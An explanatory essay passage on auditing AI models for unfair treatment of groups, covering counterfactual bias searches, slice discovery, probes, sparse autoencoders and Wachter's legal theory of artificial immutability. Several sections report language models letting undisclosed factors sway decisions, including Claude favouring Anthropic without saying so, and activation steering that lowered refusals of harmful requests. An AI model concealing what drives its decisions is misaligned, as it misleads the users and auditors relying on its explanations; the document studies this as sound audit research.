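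A model with few unverbalized biases can still be unfair. In a follow-up test on hiring, proficiency in English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, several times the effect of any factor in the table, but the search excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of its explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, had no unverbalized biases in admissions, partly because it openly guesses at applicants' backgrounds. It wrote that one applicant's name suggested a minority background and that this "adds diversity value". For one race-related factor, Grok cited race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

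The 30% limit on citations is also more lenient than it sounds. The effect and p-value that Arcuschin and colleagues report for religion imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority. Most of these flips were probably random, and Claude had no reason to mention religion in those. If it had cited religion in all of the 90 or so extra flips that favoured the minority religion, and nowhere else, the rate would have been about 26%, and the bias would still have counted as unverbalized. The actual rate was 12.4%, so Claude may have been fairly open about religion when it mattered. The result for ethnicity is much stronger, because Claude cited it in only 1.7% of flipped cases.

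### How far to trust the search

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the search finds known biases by planting some in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed Gemma to approve or reject loans according to one of 20 factors, and either to hide this or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks the explanations misclassified the factor as mentioned.

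These planted biases were easy to detect because Gemma was instructed to let the factor decide every case, whereas the natural biases change a few decisions in a hundred. The 20 factors also came from the search's own list of candidates, so the test could not measure how often o3 overlooks a factor that matters.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, and the checking model agreed with them on 84. The team also ran the loan search on Gemma 3 12B five times. The search found a bias related to gender in all five runs, to English proficiency and formal tone in four, and to minority ethnicity in two. No run contradicted another, so the findings are fairly stable, but a single run can evidently miss a real bias.

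*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection to paired inputs, which is that a model may also change its answer when only the wording changes. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They also reanalyzed an earlier medical study and found that only five of 120 tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase of similar length, and none of the five involved gender.

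McNemar's test addresses part of this objection, because general sensitivity to wording should flip decisions in both directions. It doesn't help if the rewriting model repeatedly makes the same accidental change. In the printed example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants one for a holiday with the family. Gemma may have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone. Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare each pair with paraphrases that keep the tone, which would show how much such accidental changes matter.

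For nine factors, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the résumés three times, and tested the new versions on Gemma 3 12B. The direction of each effect stayed the same, but its size depended on the wording. Spanish ability helped by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Willingness to relocate, which the search had not flagged, helped by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

Counting flips can also miss a real bias. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman consistently made "professor" less likely, but the shift was so small that it rarely changed the answer. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure such shifts directly. Arcuschin and colleagues used only the final decisions, so they could test commercial models whose probabilities they could not see.

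### Factors that someone has to name first

Before the search can test a factor, o3 has to name it and explain how to add it to a text or remove it. If a description is clear enough to guide edits to thousands of texts, people can probably also use it to tell who belongs to the group, so almost everything the search finds is human-legible. For example, people who write to their bank in a casual tone are a group that was merely missing from the list. Applicants who make mistakes in English are just as easy to describe, but the law may protect them, since poor English can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

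The method would almost certainly miss loan applicants whom a model refuses for a combination of browser, scrolling rhythm and web history. Even if the application mentioned these details and o3 proposed each of them, testing one factor at a time could fail. The bank in the previous section accepted fast scrollers with old browsers and slow scrollers with new ones, and refused the other two combinations. Changing only the browser would flip every decision, half to acceptance and half to refusal, so McNemar's test would find no effect. An analyst who looked at the number of flips as well as their balance would notice that something was wrong, but would still have to work out which combination was responsible.

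The search can also miss groups that are easy to name. The therapy chatbot described earlier learned to target users whose notes mentioned something red. Because o3 looks for factors that might sway a biased person, it might not propose a detail like a red armband, which has no obvious bearing on the advice. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias nobody proposes will go untested. Users can add their own candidates, which helps if they already suspect a particular factor.

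*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better. It starts from the judge's mistakes instead of guesses about its inputs. The program begins with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and rewrites the worse answer to exploit one of them. If the judge picks the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice, and a second model looks for new biases in the answers and the explanation. The program then rewrites the worse answers in another dataset to fit each candidate bias and keeps the candidate if the judge's error rate rises.

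This gave between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, including a preference for answers that sound novel. The biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. Lai and colleagues count any rise in the error rate as a bias, so some of the biases may be noise. Using the judges' explanations can lead to candidates that nobody would have guessed from the inputs, but a factor that a judge leaves out of its explanation will be harder to find. The method also tests features of answers, not groups of people, and it too can only test a factor that has been described in words.

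Later work in 2026 has kept this requirement. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score answers during training. It proposes explanations for cases where the scores conflict with human preferences, then keeps those that pass a test with edits in both directions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote their paired prompts by hand and found undisclosed influences in newer models than those Arcuschin and colleagues tested. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this.

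An auditor may also notice that something is wrong without being able to say what. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), AI agents tried to identify biases that researchers had deliberately trained into medical models. One model chose doses that were too low for an Asian patient. An agent that saw only the model's answers described them as clinically unsound, while an agent that could also read signals from inside the model identified the underdosing. Access to these signals improved the results for racial bias but worsened them for age bias.

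## Groups found inside models, and whether people can describe them

The search for unmentioned factors works only if someone names a factor before the test. An auditor who can look inside a model can instead find cases that the model represents alike and treats badly, then try to describe them. Researchers start with the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while it processes an input. They cluster these or similar lists together with the model's errors, train small classifiers to detect what the model has inferred about its user, or split the activations into thousands of features. In the most careful experiment on describing such cases, people often got the description wrong.

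### Clustering inputs together with errors

A slice is a subset of the data on which a model performs worse than it does overall. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices in material such as photographs, where no column of data records what each item contains. One of them, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) present in *Domino*, has three steps:

1. Embed. A separate model turns each picture into an embedding. For photographs this is CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures and places a picture close to phrases that fit it.
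2. Slice. A mixture model sorts the pictures into slices, on the assumption that pictures in the same slice have similar embeddings, similar true labels and similar predictions.
3. Describe. The program averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase from a prepared list that best fits the remainder.

The second step looks for the slices that maximise

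Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

Sⱼ is slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of picture i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the audited model's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the errors count compared with the similarity of the pictures. Suppose the model gets a picture wrong, the picture's appearance fits two slices equally well, and the model makes the same error on 80% of the first slice and 20% of the second. With γ = 1, the picture is four times as likely to belong to the first slice as to the second. With γ = 10, it is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A high γ therefore fills some slices with errors.

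Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with at least one slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model failed. But every test slice came from labels already in a dataset, so the results can't show whether Domino finds groups that have no name. The third step also returns a phrase for every slice, even if no phrase fits.

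*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, an algorithm that uses the audited model's own activations instead of CLIP. It reduces them to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence before clustering. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, a model's own activations generally gave worse slices than CLIP did. The gap was much smaller when the model's failures came from a misleading correlation, presumably because its activations then recorded the feature it relied on. A bank's model that refuses people because of their browser and scrolling rhythm would be relying on such a correlation, so its own activations may be a good place to look for the group it refuses.

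### Coherent slices and wrong descriptions

Researchers had often judged slices by whether someone could say what the pictures had in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are true. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices per object. For a baseline, the researchers drew random photographs in which the model had missed the object, as a developer without a special tool might, bringing the total to 60 slices.

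The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice appeared as 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. For each slice, the student wrote a hypothesis describing a group of photographs on which the model seemed to do badly, then selected the photographs in that group. Three students saw each slice, and the 15 students produced 180 hypotheses in total.

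To check each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they fit the description, then confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model detected the object at least 20 percentage points less often in these photographs than in typical photographs of the same object. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matches.

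| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fit the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Students found PlaneSpot's slices about as coherent as Domino's, yet half of what they concluded from PlaneSpot's slices was false. Of all hypotheses from the two algorithms, 61% were correct, and the figure was 60% for those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures. The correlation between the number of fitting pictures and the size of the model's failure was 0.08. With about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3, so coherence may help a little, but not enough for an auditor to rely on it.

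Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people because they look for errors. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of broccoli on pizza and the model misses the broccoli in 20 of them, which is its usual rate. An algorithm that favours errors may put those 20 in one slice. Anyone who sees the slice will describe it as "broccoli on pizza", but that description fits all 100 pictures, and the model does no worse on those than elsewhere.

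The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30% of the 40. If two people describe the same slice differently, an auditor has two groups to test, and both descriptions may be wrong.

The share of correct hypotheses depends on how the researchers measured failure. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the comparison pictures but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures, because CLIP tends to pick clear views. A group with a detection rate of 65% would therefore count as a failure, even though the model did better on it than on broccoli in general. Johnson and colleagues used this comparison because CLIP had chosen both samples. Comparing with all broccoli pictures lowered the share of correct hypotheses but did not change their conclusions. Experts who know their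 data well might do better than students. But photographs are easy to interpret, and few people could look at 20 records of scrolling speeds and say what they had in common.

Later work has put more effort into checking. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats the warning that a model may fail on a slice but not on the complete group, and offers a tool that gathers all the examples that fit a given description. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failure patterns and a second model to check the images for them. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) requires descriptions to be proposed and validated in separate steps, as the auditors of the Dutch student grants did by setting data aside.

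*CB-SLICE* (2026) still prefers slices whose members all come from the same true slice to slices that contain all of a true slice's members. This is reasonable in its tests, where the model does badly on the whole of each true slice. An auditor can't assume this, and pure but incomplete slices misled Johnson and colleagues' students.

### Reading what a model infers about its user

Slice discovery needs to know where the model was wrong, which is often unclear when a chatbot gives advice. An alternative is to ask what the model has inferred about the person it is advising. A probe is a small classifier that reads one attribute from the activations, usually in the form

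p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. The weights define a direction, and the further a user's activations lie along it, the surer the probe is that the user has the attribute. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes for age, gender, race and socio-economic status on between 442 and 1,282 short introductions per attribute. They ended each with the start of a sentence in which the model would guess the attribute, and added a category for introductions that gave no information.

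A probe may be accurate only because the wording of a conversation reveals the attribute. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined published probes that read age, gender, education and socio-economic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal the attribute, so the probes' accuracy does not establish whether the model forms an internal representation of its user.

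Probes trained on messages in which users state an attribute outright work badly on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. The natural conversations were labelled with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so these scores measure how well a probe detects what the model has inferred about the user, which may be wrong. This is useful for an audit because a model can only act on what it has inferred.

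A model can react to the way someone writes without assigning them to any category. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to guess users' race. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99% of the time when the users stated their race, but at most 15% of the time from dialect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two versions of 1,034 prompts that differed in a style of wording associated with gender, and also varied the name at the end. Probes recognised the style with more than 97% accuracy and the gender of the name with 72% at best. Only the style changed the model's answers, so a test that compared only male and female names would have found no difference. A group defined by its writing style is easy to describe, and this one may well be a proxy for a protected group.

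A probe can also be mislabelled. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained one to recognise white patients from indirect cues such as language and country. The probe pointed towards words for Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most frequent language among white patients in the data. Clusters of activations can mislead in the same way. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), written profiles of users formed clearly separate groups inside a model, but the groups reflected how the profiles were worded. For 1,500 users, the groups matched the users' favourite genres no better than chance.

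Researchers have to choose a probe's attribute in advance, and Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the 13 they used. They still found a pattern that was not on their list, in which the directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational manner almost coincided. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 towards good intentions, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Pushing the activations along the direction for gender had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction.

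If the model has a single scale for all four traits, it may treat a sceptical but honest user much like a malicious one, though Holmov and colleagues did not test this. The overlap could also come from their data, because more than half of their texts were adversarial prompts, in which hostility, distrust and bad intentions presumably go together.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of attributes. It learns to rebuild each list of activations h from a few features, which it chooses from a stock of many thousands:

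f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The entries of f are the strengths of the features, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises features for being active, so that most strengths are zero for any one input. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. Some variants of this basic version enforce sparsity in other ways.

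If the bank's model read applications as text, an auditor could compare features between favoured and disfavoured applicants as follows:

1. Match each refused applicant with an accepted one who has the same income and debts.
2. For each feature, compute its average strength among the refused applicants minus its average among the accepted ones.
3. Rank the features by this difference, relative to how much it would vary by chance.
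4. Measure the top features again on new applicants.
5. Strengthen or weaken each remaining feature inside the model and see whether the decisions change.

The fourth step is essential because 800 of 16,000 features would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The first step can also produce a circular finding. By the end of an application, the model's output may be nearly settled, so the top feature may simply represent "about to refuse". Using activations from earlier in the text reduces this risk.

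Researchers have mostly made such comparisons for differences they could name. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, generates pairs of replies that differ in format, finds the features that respond to the difference and suppresses them in models that score replies. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) looked for race in a Gemma model that made credit decisions. It ranked features by how closely they followed an applicant's race after adjusting for credit data. No feature isolated race, although changing the activations directly showed that racial information affected the decisions. The study suggests that the information may be spread over many features, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 features was too small. Since the method missed even an easily named group, an auditor who finds no suspicious feature can't conclude that the model doesn't single out any group.

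### How to score a label

A feature is at first identified only by a number, such as 4,017. There are far too many features for people to go through, so researchers have language models label them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 for single neurons. One model reads texts in which the feature is strongly active and writes a label, such as "mentions of night work". Another model is given only the label and predicts how active the feature will be in new texts. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In a simpler variant, the second model is given a mixture of texts and picks the ones it expects to activate the feature. This is the same test that the analyst's colleagues applied to the description of football fans, except that a language model takes their place.

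A bad score may mean that the feature matches no human concept, but there are other possible causes. The labeller may have chosen the wrong label because it saw too few examples, or only those that activate the feature most strongly. The feature may also respond to more than one concept. If it responds to both night work and recipes, the label "night work" will fail on the recipes, although two labels together would do well. An auditor can check for this by sorting the texts that activate the feature into clusters and labelling each cluster separately. A new labeller, a human expert or a larger autoencoder may also solve the problem. If all of these fail, it becomes more likely that no short description exists.

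Scores have improved with better tools, which suggests that the tools caused some of the failures. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a system that compresses activations into a short list of concepts and answers questions about the model from that list. Its concepts' label scores rose with more training data, and the system could report user attributes that the model had inferred.

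In 2025, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found features about as easy to label as those in trained models. A good score for a label therefore shows that the feature follows something people recognise in the text, but not that the model uses the feature to decide anything.

### Putting activations into words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations directly into text, without using features. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. The descriptions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The rest may include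 distinctions that are hard to put into words, but it also includes whatever the two copies failed to learn.

This method helped explain a case of unequal treatment that nobody had been looking for. When users wrote entirely in English, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that touched on suicide, the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken faint, misleading cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then found the probable cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not.

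The people affected were English-speaking users whose wording the model associated with a different first language. That description covers what the model inferred, but a reader could not use it to predict which users would get a Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the descriptions contain invented details, although the general theme is usually right. They therefore checked their conclusions in other ways. For example, when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian.

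Other differences in treatment still lack an explanation. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude the names of 280 users, a quarter of them well-known people in AI. Only 23 of the 280 were safety researchers, but they made up eight of the ten users whose names changed Claude's behaviour most. With borderline requests, Claude Sonnet 5 was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 7 percentage points less often than of ordinary users, and of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned who the user was. Few auditors would have thought to include AI safety researchers as a group, though anyone could name it.

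### Acting on a group without a description

Suppose an auditor finds a direction in the bank's model that no label explains, but that gives every applicant a score. The model refuses 40% of applicants with high scores, but only 15% of other applicants with the same income and debts, and the gap recurs in new data. Anyone with access to the model can use the scores to identify the group and repeat the measurement. If a change along the direction also changes decisions, the auditor has good evidence that the model uses it. The bank could then have staff review the group's applications or correct the model.

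Here, leaving a group unlabeled may be better than labeling it wrongly. Johnson and colleagues point out that a company that is wrong about where its model fails can waste money on the wrong data and even make the model worse for other groups. The 25-point gap the auditor found exists for those particular applicants, whatever they have in common.

Judging whether the gap is justified is much harder. If the group consisted of night-shift workers, a credit expert could consider whether irregular hours affect repayment. An auditor who has only a group number must rely entirely on repayment records, which the bank lacks for the people it refused. An applicant has even less information. The bank can tell her that she belongs to group 4,017, but not what that means about her or what she could change.

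The number may also lose its meaning when the bank retrains its model. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that even sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Directions transfer between models better, but only partly. Holmov and colleagues transferred user representations between three language models. Where two models' conclusions about a user differed, the transfer made the second model's conclusion match the first's in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random transfer. An auditor should therefore keep the applications as well as the direction, to test whether the next version of the model still refuses 40% of them.

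Except for Domino, these methods require access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Domino makes its own embeddings and needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. An outside auditor could use a similar method on the bank's decisions, but might miss a group that only the bank's model distinguishes.

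## A proposal to protect algorithmic groups under discrimination law

Even if an auditor shows that a bank refuses an unexplained group without good reason, the bank may not have broken discrimination law, because the group is not on the list of protected grounds. Wachter argues that the law should protect such groups. She tries three arguments from existing legal theory, finds that none works, and proposes her own theory, artificial immutability.

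A hypothetical applicant, Nora, helps explain the argument. She applies to the bank in the loan example. Her income and debts would satisfy most lenders, but she uses an old browser, scrolls quickly and has an unusual web history, and the bank's model refuses nearly everyone with that combination.

### Three routes that fail

The most direct route is to show that Nora's group resembles the groups already on the list. Scholars disagree about what those groups share, and Wachter collects four suggestions.

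One basis for protection is immutability, the idea that nobody should suffer for a trait they cannot change. But few people object to child labour laws, which treat people differently by age. The law also protects some things people can change, so an employer may not demand that a worker change religion or avoid pregnancy. Many scholars therefore extend protection to fundamental choices. Nora's scrolling would not qualify, because it is neither inborn nor a choice that matters to who she is.

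Another suggestion, that protected traits are irrelevant to merit, faces several objections. An employer with racist customers may find that race affects profits, but the law still forbids using it. The law also lets private employers use many irrelevant criteria, such as star signs. And a machine learning program that searches for correlations can make almost any trait relevant. If people who like the colour green repay loans more often, a lender can call liking green relevant, so a ban on irrelevant criteria would hardly restrict the lender.

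Nora's group also lacks a history of oppression. The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan does not require a long history, but he does require a substantial and lasting disadvantage that usually affects more than one area of life. Iyiola Solanke, who bases protection on stigma, asks among other things whether a mark serves as a social label. Nobody looks down on fast scrollers, because nobody knows who they are. Nora may also leave the group when she buys a new computer.

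The remaining suggestion is social salience, which means membership of the group affects how people deal with each other in many settings. Sophia Moreau, a philosopher of law, uses this criterion to explain why the law does not protect people with bushy eyebrows, and it also excludes fast scrollers.

These four features help explain which groups the law already protects, but they do less to limit which groups it can add. Wachter mentions an American statute that prohibits employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. It protects people with a genetic risk of disease, although they were not a traditionally stigmatised group. The statute shows that a group can gain protection without a history of oppression, though genes are immutable in the ordinary sense and a person's choice of browser is not.

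The second route starts from why discrimination is wrong. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong when someone with power demeans another person. Others point to disrespect, prejudice or stigma. Wachter concludes that all these accounts involve an assumption of moral superiority, which a bank that is only optimising its model need not make.

That summary oversimplifies. Wachter herself reports that Richard Arneson considers it wrongful for residents to keep black people out of a neighbourhood only to protect house prices, which requires no contempt. Moreau objects to burdening people with others' assumptions about their traits when they choose a job or a place to shop. Nora could make much the same complaint, although Moreau would not call it discrimination unless the group were socially salient. Wachter's own theory is close to Moreau's concern with freedom.

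The third route is based on the law's aim of closing gaps between groups, such as the gap between women and men. Wachter objects that an algorithmic group often has no fixed counterpart that does better. But an auditor with the bank's records can still compare Nora's group with applicants who have the same income and debts, whatever browsers they use. The comparison would reveal a gap at this bank, though not the kind of lasting social division the law is meant to remove.

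### An argument from control

Instead of asking which groups deserve protection, Wachter asks what the law protects people's access to. Scholars dispute whether its basic value is equality, liberty or dignity, but most agree that people should be able to get an education, a job, health care, housing and financial services, and to plan their lives accordingly. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Discrimination law protects access to these goods and people's ability to steer their own lives.
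2. For that reason, it is suspicious of decisions based on traits that people cannot control.
3. Members of algorithmic groups cannot, in practice, control whether they belong.
4. The law should therefore be suspicious of decisions based on these groups too.

A prejudiced bank manager and a model with no prejudice can both deny Nora a loan because of something she cannot influence. The manager's refusal is also an insult, but both refusals have the same effect on her plans.

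Wachter proposes that a decision rule should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent, and ethically and normatively acceptable. In university admissions, for example, pupils know that grades count, so they can study for years expecting that grades will still count when they apply. Grades are also clearly connected with academic ability, despite their racial and gender biases, whereas dog ownership is not. An acceptable rule complies with the law and with social norms.

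Empirical coherence is the hardest of the four criteria to apply, because Wachter accepts either a proven connection or an intuitive one, and intuition is a poor guide. The Dutch checks on young vocational students seemed plausible but had little evidence behind them. Website data do help predict loan defaults, even though they seem an absurd basis for lending. Nora's bank may satisfy this criterion if a tested correlation counts as proof. If only a causal explanation counts, the bank will have difficulty meeting it, as will lenders that use many conventional credit scores.

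### Five sources of artificial immutability

A characteristic is artificially immutable if people cannot control it because of the way a system creates and uses it, rather than because of birth or genetics. Wachter identifies five sources of this condition, and Nora could encounter all of them:

- Opacity. Nora does not know that the bank records her scrolling, that the model has grouped her with other people, or what the grouping means for her application. Opacity comes in degrees, and when it is complete she has no way to prepare.
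- Vagueness. The bank tells her that it considers "online behaviour". She still cannot tell what good behaviour is, or how much it counts compared with her income.
- Instability. She learns that her browser counted against her and installs a new one. By then the bank has retrained its model, which now gives more weight to shopping habits.
- Involuntariness and invisibility. She never decided to scroll at that speed, and the website measured it without her noticing. Software for job interviews can similarly record eye movements or a heartbeat.
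- Lack of a social concept. People do not think of fast scrollers with old browsers and unusual web histories as a kind of person. Nora cannot ask friends whether they belong, or look up advice for people like her.

Only the last source relates to how hard a group is to understand. Even if Nora's group turns out to be one that people can understand and is merely missing from the list, she still lost the loan for something she did not know about and could not plan for.

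Conversely, the theory gives less protection to groups that everyone understands. If a bank secretly marks down dog owners, they have no control. Once it announces the policy, they know they are in the group and how that counts against them. Wachter would then ask whether the bank can reasonably expect people to give up their dogs. She asks the same about religion and pregnancy, where the law has already settled the question. For dog owners, she says the answer depends on the context.

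### Why disclosure is not enough

Many proposals for regulating algorithms rely on transparency. Wachter replies that people want to know the rules mainly so that they can act on them. Telling job applicants that software is tracking their eyes gives them little power over how their eyes move. Nora would likewise gain hardly any control if the bank sent her a formula with thousands of weights.

She can, however, replace her browser in minutes. Disclosure would give her control, but she would get the loan for installing a program that does not make her any more likely to repay. Other applicants would soon do the same, and the browser would stop predicting defaults. The bank would then look for a new signal, making the rule unstable again.

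This is a better argument for empirical coherence than an appeal to intuition. If a bank announces that it rewards people who pay their bills on time, applicants who try to improve their chances will pay more bills on time, which is what a lender wants anyway. Such a rule can stay public and useful for years, while a rule about browsers usually has to stay secret to keep working.

### The right to reasonable inferences

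Wachter does not claim that every use of an artificially immutable characteristic is wrong. Airlines may insist on good eyesight in pilots, who cannot choose it. To decide which uses are justified, she turns to an earlier proposal. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argued that EU data protection law gives people some control over the data a company collects about them, but very little over what the company concludes from those data. They proposed that before a company widely uses a high-risk inference, such as "this person will default", it should have to explain three things:

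1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant to this type of decision and acceptable for it;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The people concerned could later challenge an inference as unreasonable. An inference would count as high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and is used for an important decision. The prediction about Nora fits the last description because the refusal makes it impossible to check. Wachter and Mittelstadt considered requiring both the damage and the difficulty of verification, but thought this might set the threshold too high. They would let companies experiment without prior justification and would apply the right even when a person makes the final decision. From 2010, German data protection law had similar requirements for credit scoring,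 but that provision is no longer in force.

The main advantage for people in unnamed groups is that the bank would have to justify its use of scrolling speed first, even if no one had complained. Nora would not need to find the other fast scrollers, describe what they have in common or prove that they do worse than other people.

The bank could check whether its model is reliable by testing it on new borrowers. Whether it is acceptable to judge someone by their browser is much harder to settle. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest weighing the damage to privacy or reputation against the expected benefit, and they do not want companies to do this alone. This gives regulators a procedure, but no standard for judging an inference that is accurate, useful and strange.

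### Whether any credit score would pass

Conventional credit scoring also has several of the five features. Lenders often keep their formulas secret and revise them from time to time. Applicants may know that missed payments count against them, but not by how much. A loan officer who decides by personal impression uses even vaguer criteria. If any one of the five features makes a characteristic immutable, and immutability makes using it wrong, then hardly any way of choosing borrowers is acceptable.

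Wachter avoids this conclusion by treating immutability and justification as separate questions. On that reading, her theory allows statistical scoring but requires lenders to justify nearly all of it, which seems reasonable for loans, jobs and housing. But immutability then does little to separate good scores from bad ones. That distinction depends mostly on a standard of justification, which she has not yet supplied.

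Her stricter statements are harder to defend. At one point she writes that decisions should be "based solely on characteristics within a person's control". If Nora's income had fallen because her employer closed, the loss would have been outside her control, but any responsible lender would take it into account.

Few direct replies to the theory seem to have been published. Brand (2022), in *AI and anti-discrimination law*, comments on a talk that Wachter gave about it, and contrasts immutable features such as sex and skin colour with test scores. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because scores depend partly on talent. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already noted, in a footnote citing Janneke Gerards, that people cannot change their talent or intelligence either, yet employers may legitimately select for them, so immutability alone does not explain why selecting by ethnicity is forbidden.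 The later theory can accommodate this objection only if immutability is a reason to ask for a justification of unequal treatment, not a reason to forbid it.

A more selective version would require a stronger justification as the number and severity of the sources increase. Nora faces all five, some in an extreme form. By contrast, someone with a conventional credit score usually knows at least that paying debts on time will help. The selective version would therefore treat Nora's case as worse than an ordinary refusal, without implying that every lender has acted wrongly.

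### Inequality or unfair procedure

Nora's neighbour, who scrolls slowly and got a loan, knew no more about the rule than she did and could not have planned for it either. If the wrong is the lack of control, the bank has wronged them both equally, and they differ only in the result.

Two imaginary banks further illustrate the difference between control and equality. One draws lots among all applicants who can afford a loan. Everyone has the same chance, so nobody suffers discrimination in the usual sense, but applicants lack control because they can't improve their odds. The other bank announces ten years in advance that it will not lend to dog owners. Its rule is stable and transparent, and people can plan around it, but it violates equality because it treats a group worse for no good reason.

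Wachter's theory is therefore mainly about unfair procedure, even though she presents it as a theory of discrimination. She uses discrimination law because the loss to the individual is the same. But unfair procedure would be easier for Nora to prove, because she would need only evidence of how the bank decided, which the right to reasonable inferences would give her. To prove inequality, she would have to compare groups, which she can hardly do without the bank's data.

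The strength of a procedural complaint also depends on who made the decision. Wachter notes that public bodies have a well-established duty not to act irrationally or arbitrarily. The Dutch students, whatever their ethnic background, could therefore object to checks based on poor predictors. Many scholars deny that private companies owe people the same duty, so a procedural complaint against a bank needs a further basis.

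### When every lender refuses the same people

Wachter cites, among others, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who find nothing wrong with an arbitrary decision in itself. In their view, an employer who hires only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the other applicants. They call a rule arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. If Nora complains that the bank's rule is arbitrary in this sense, she is claiming that the bank owes it to her to pursue its profits more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does.

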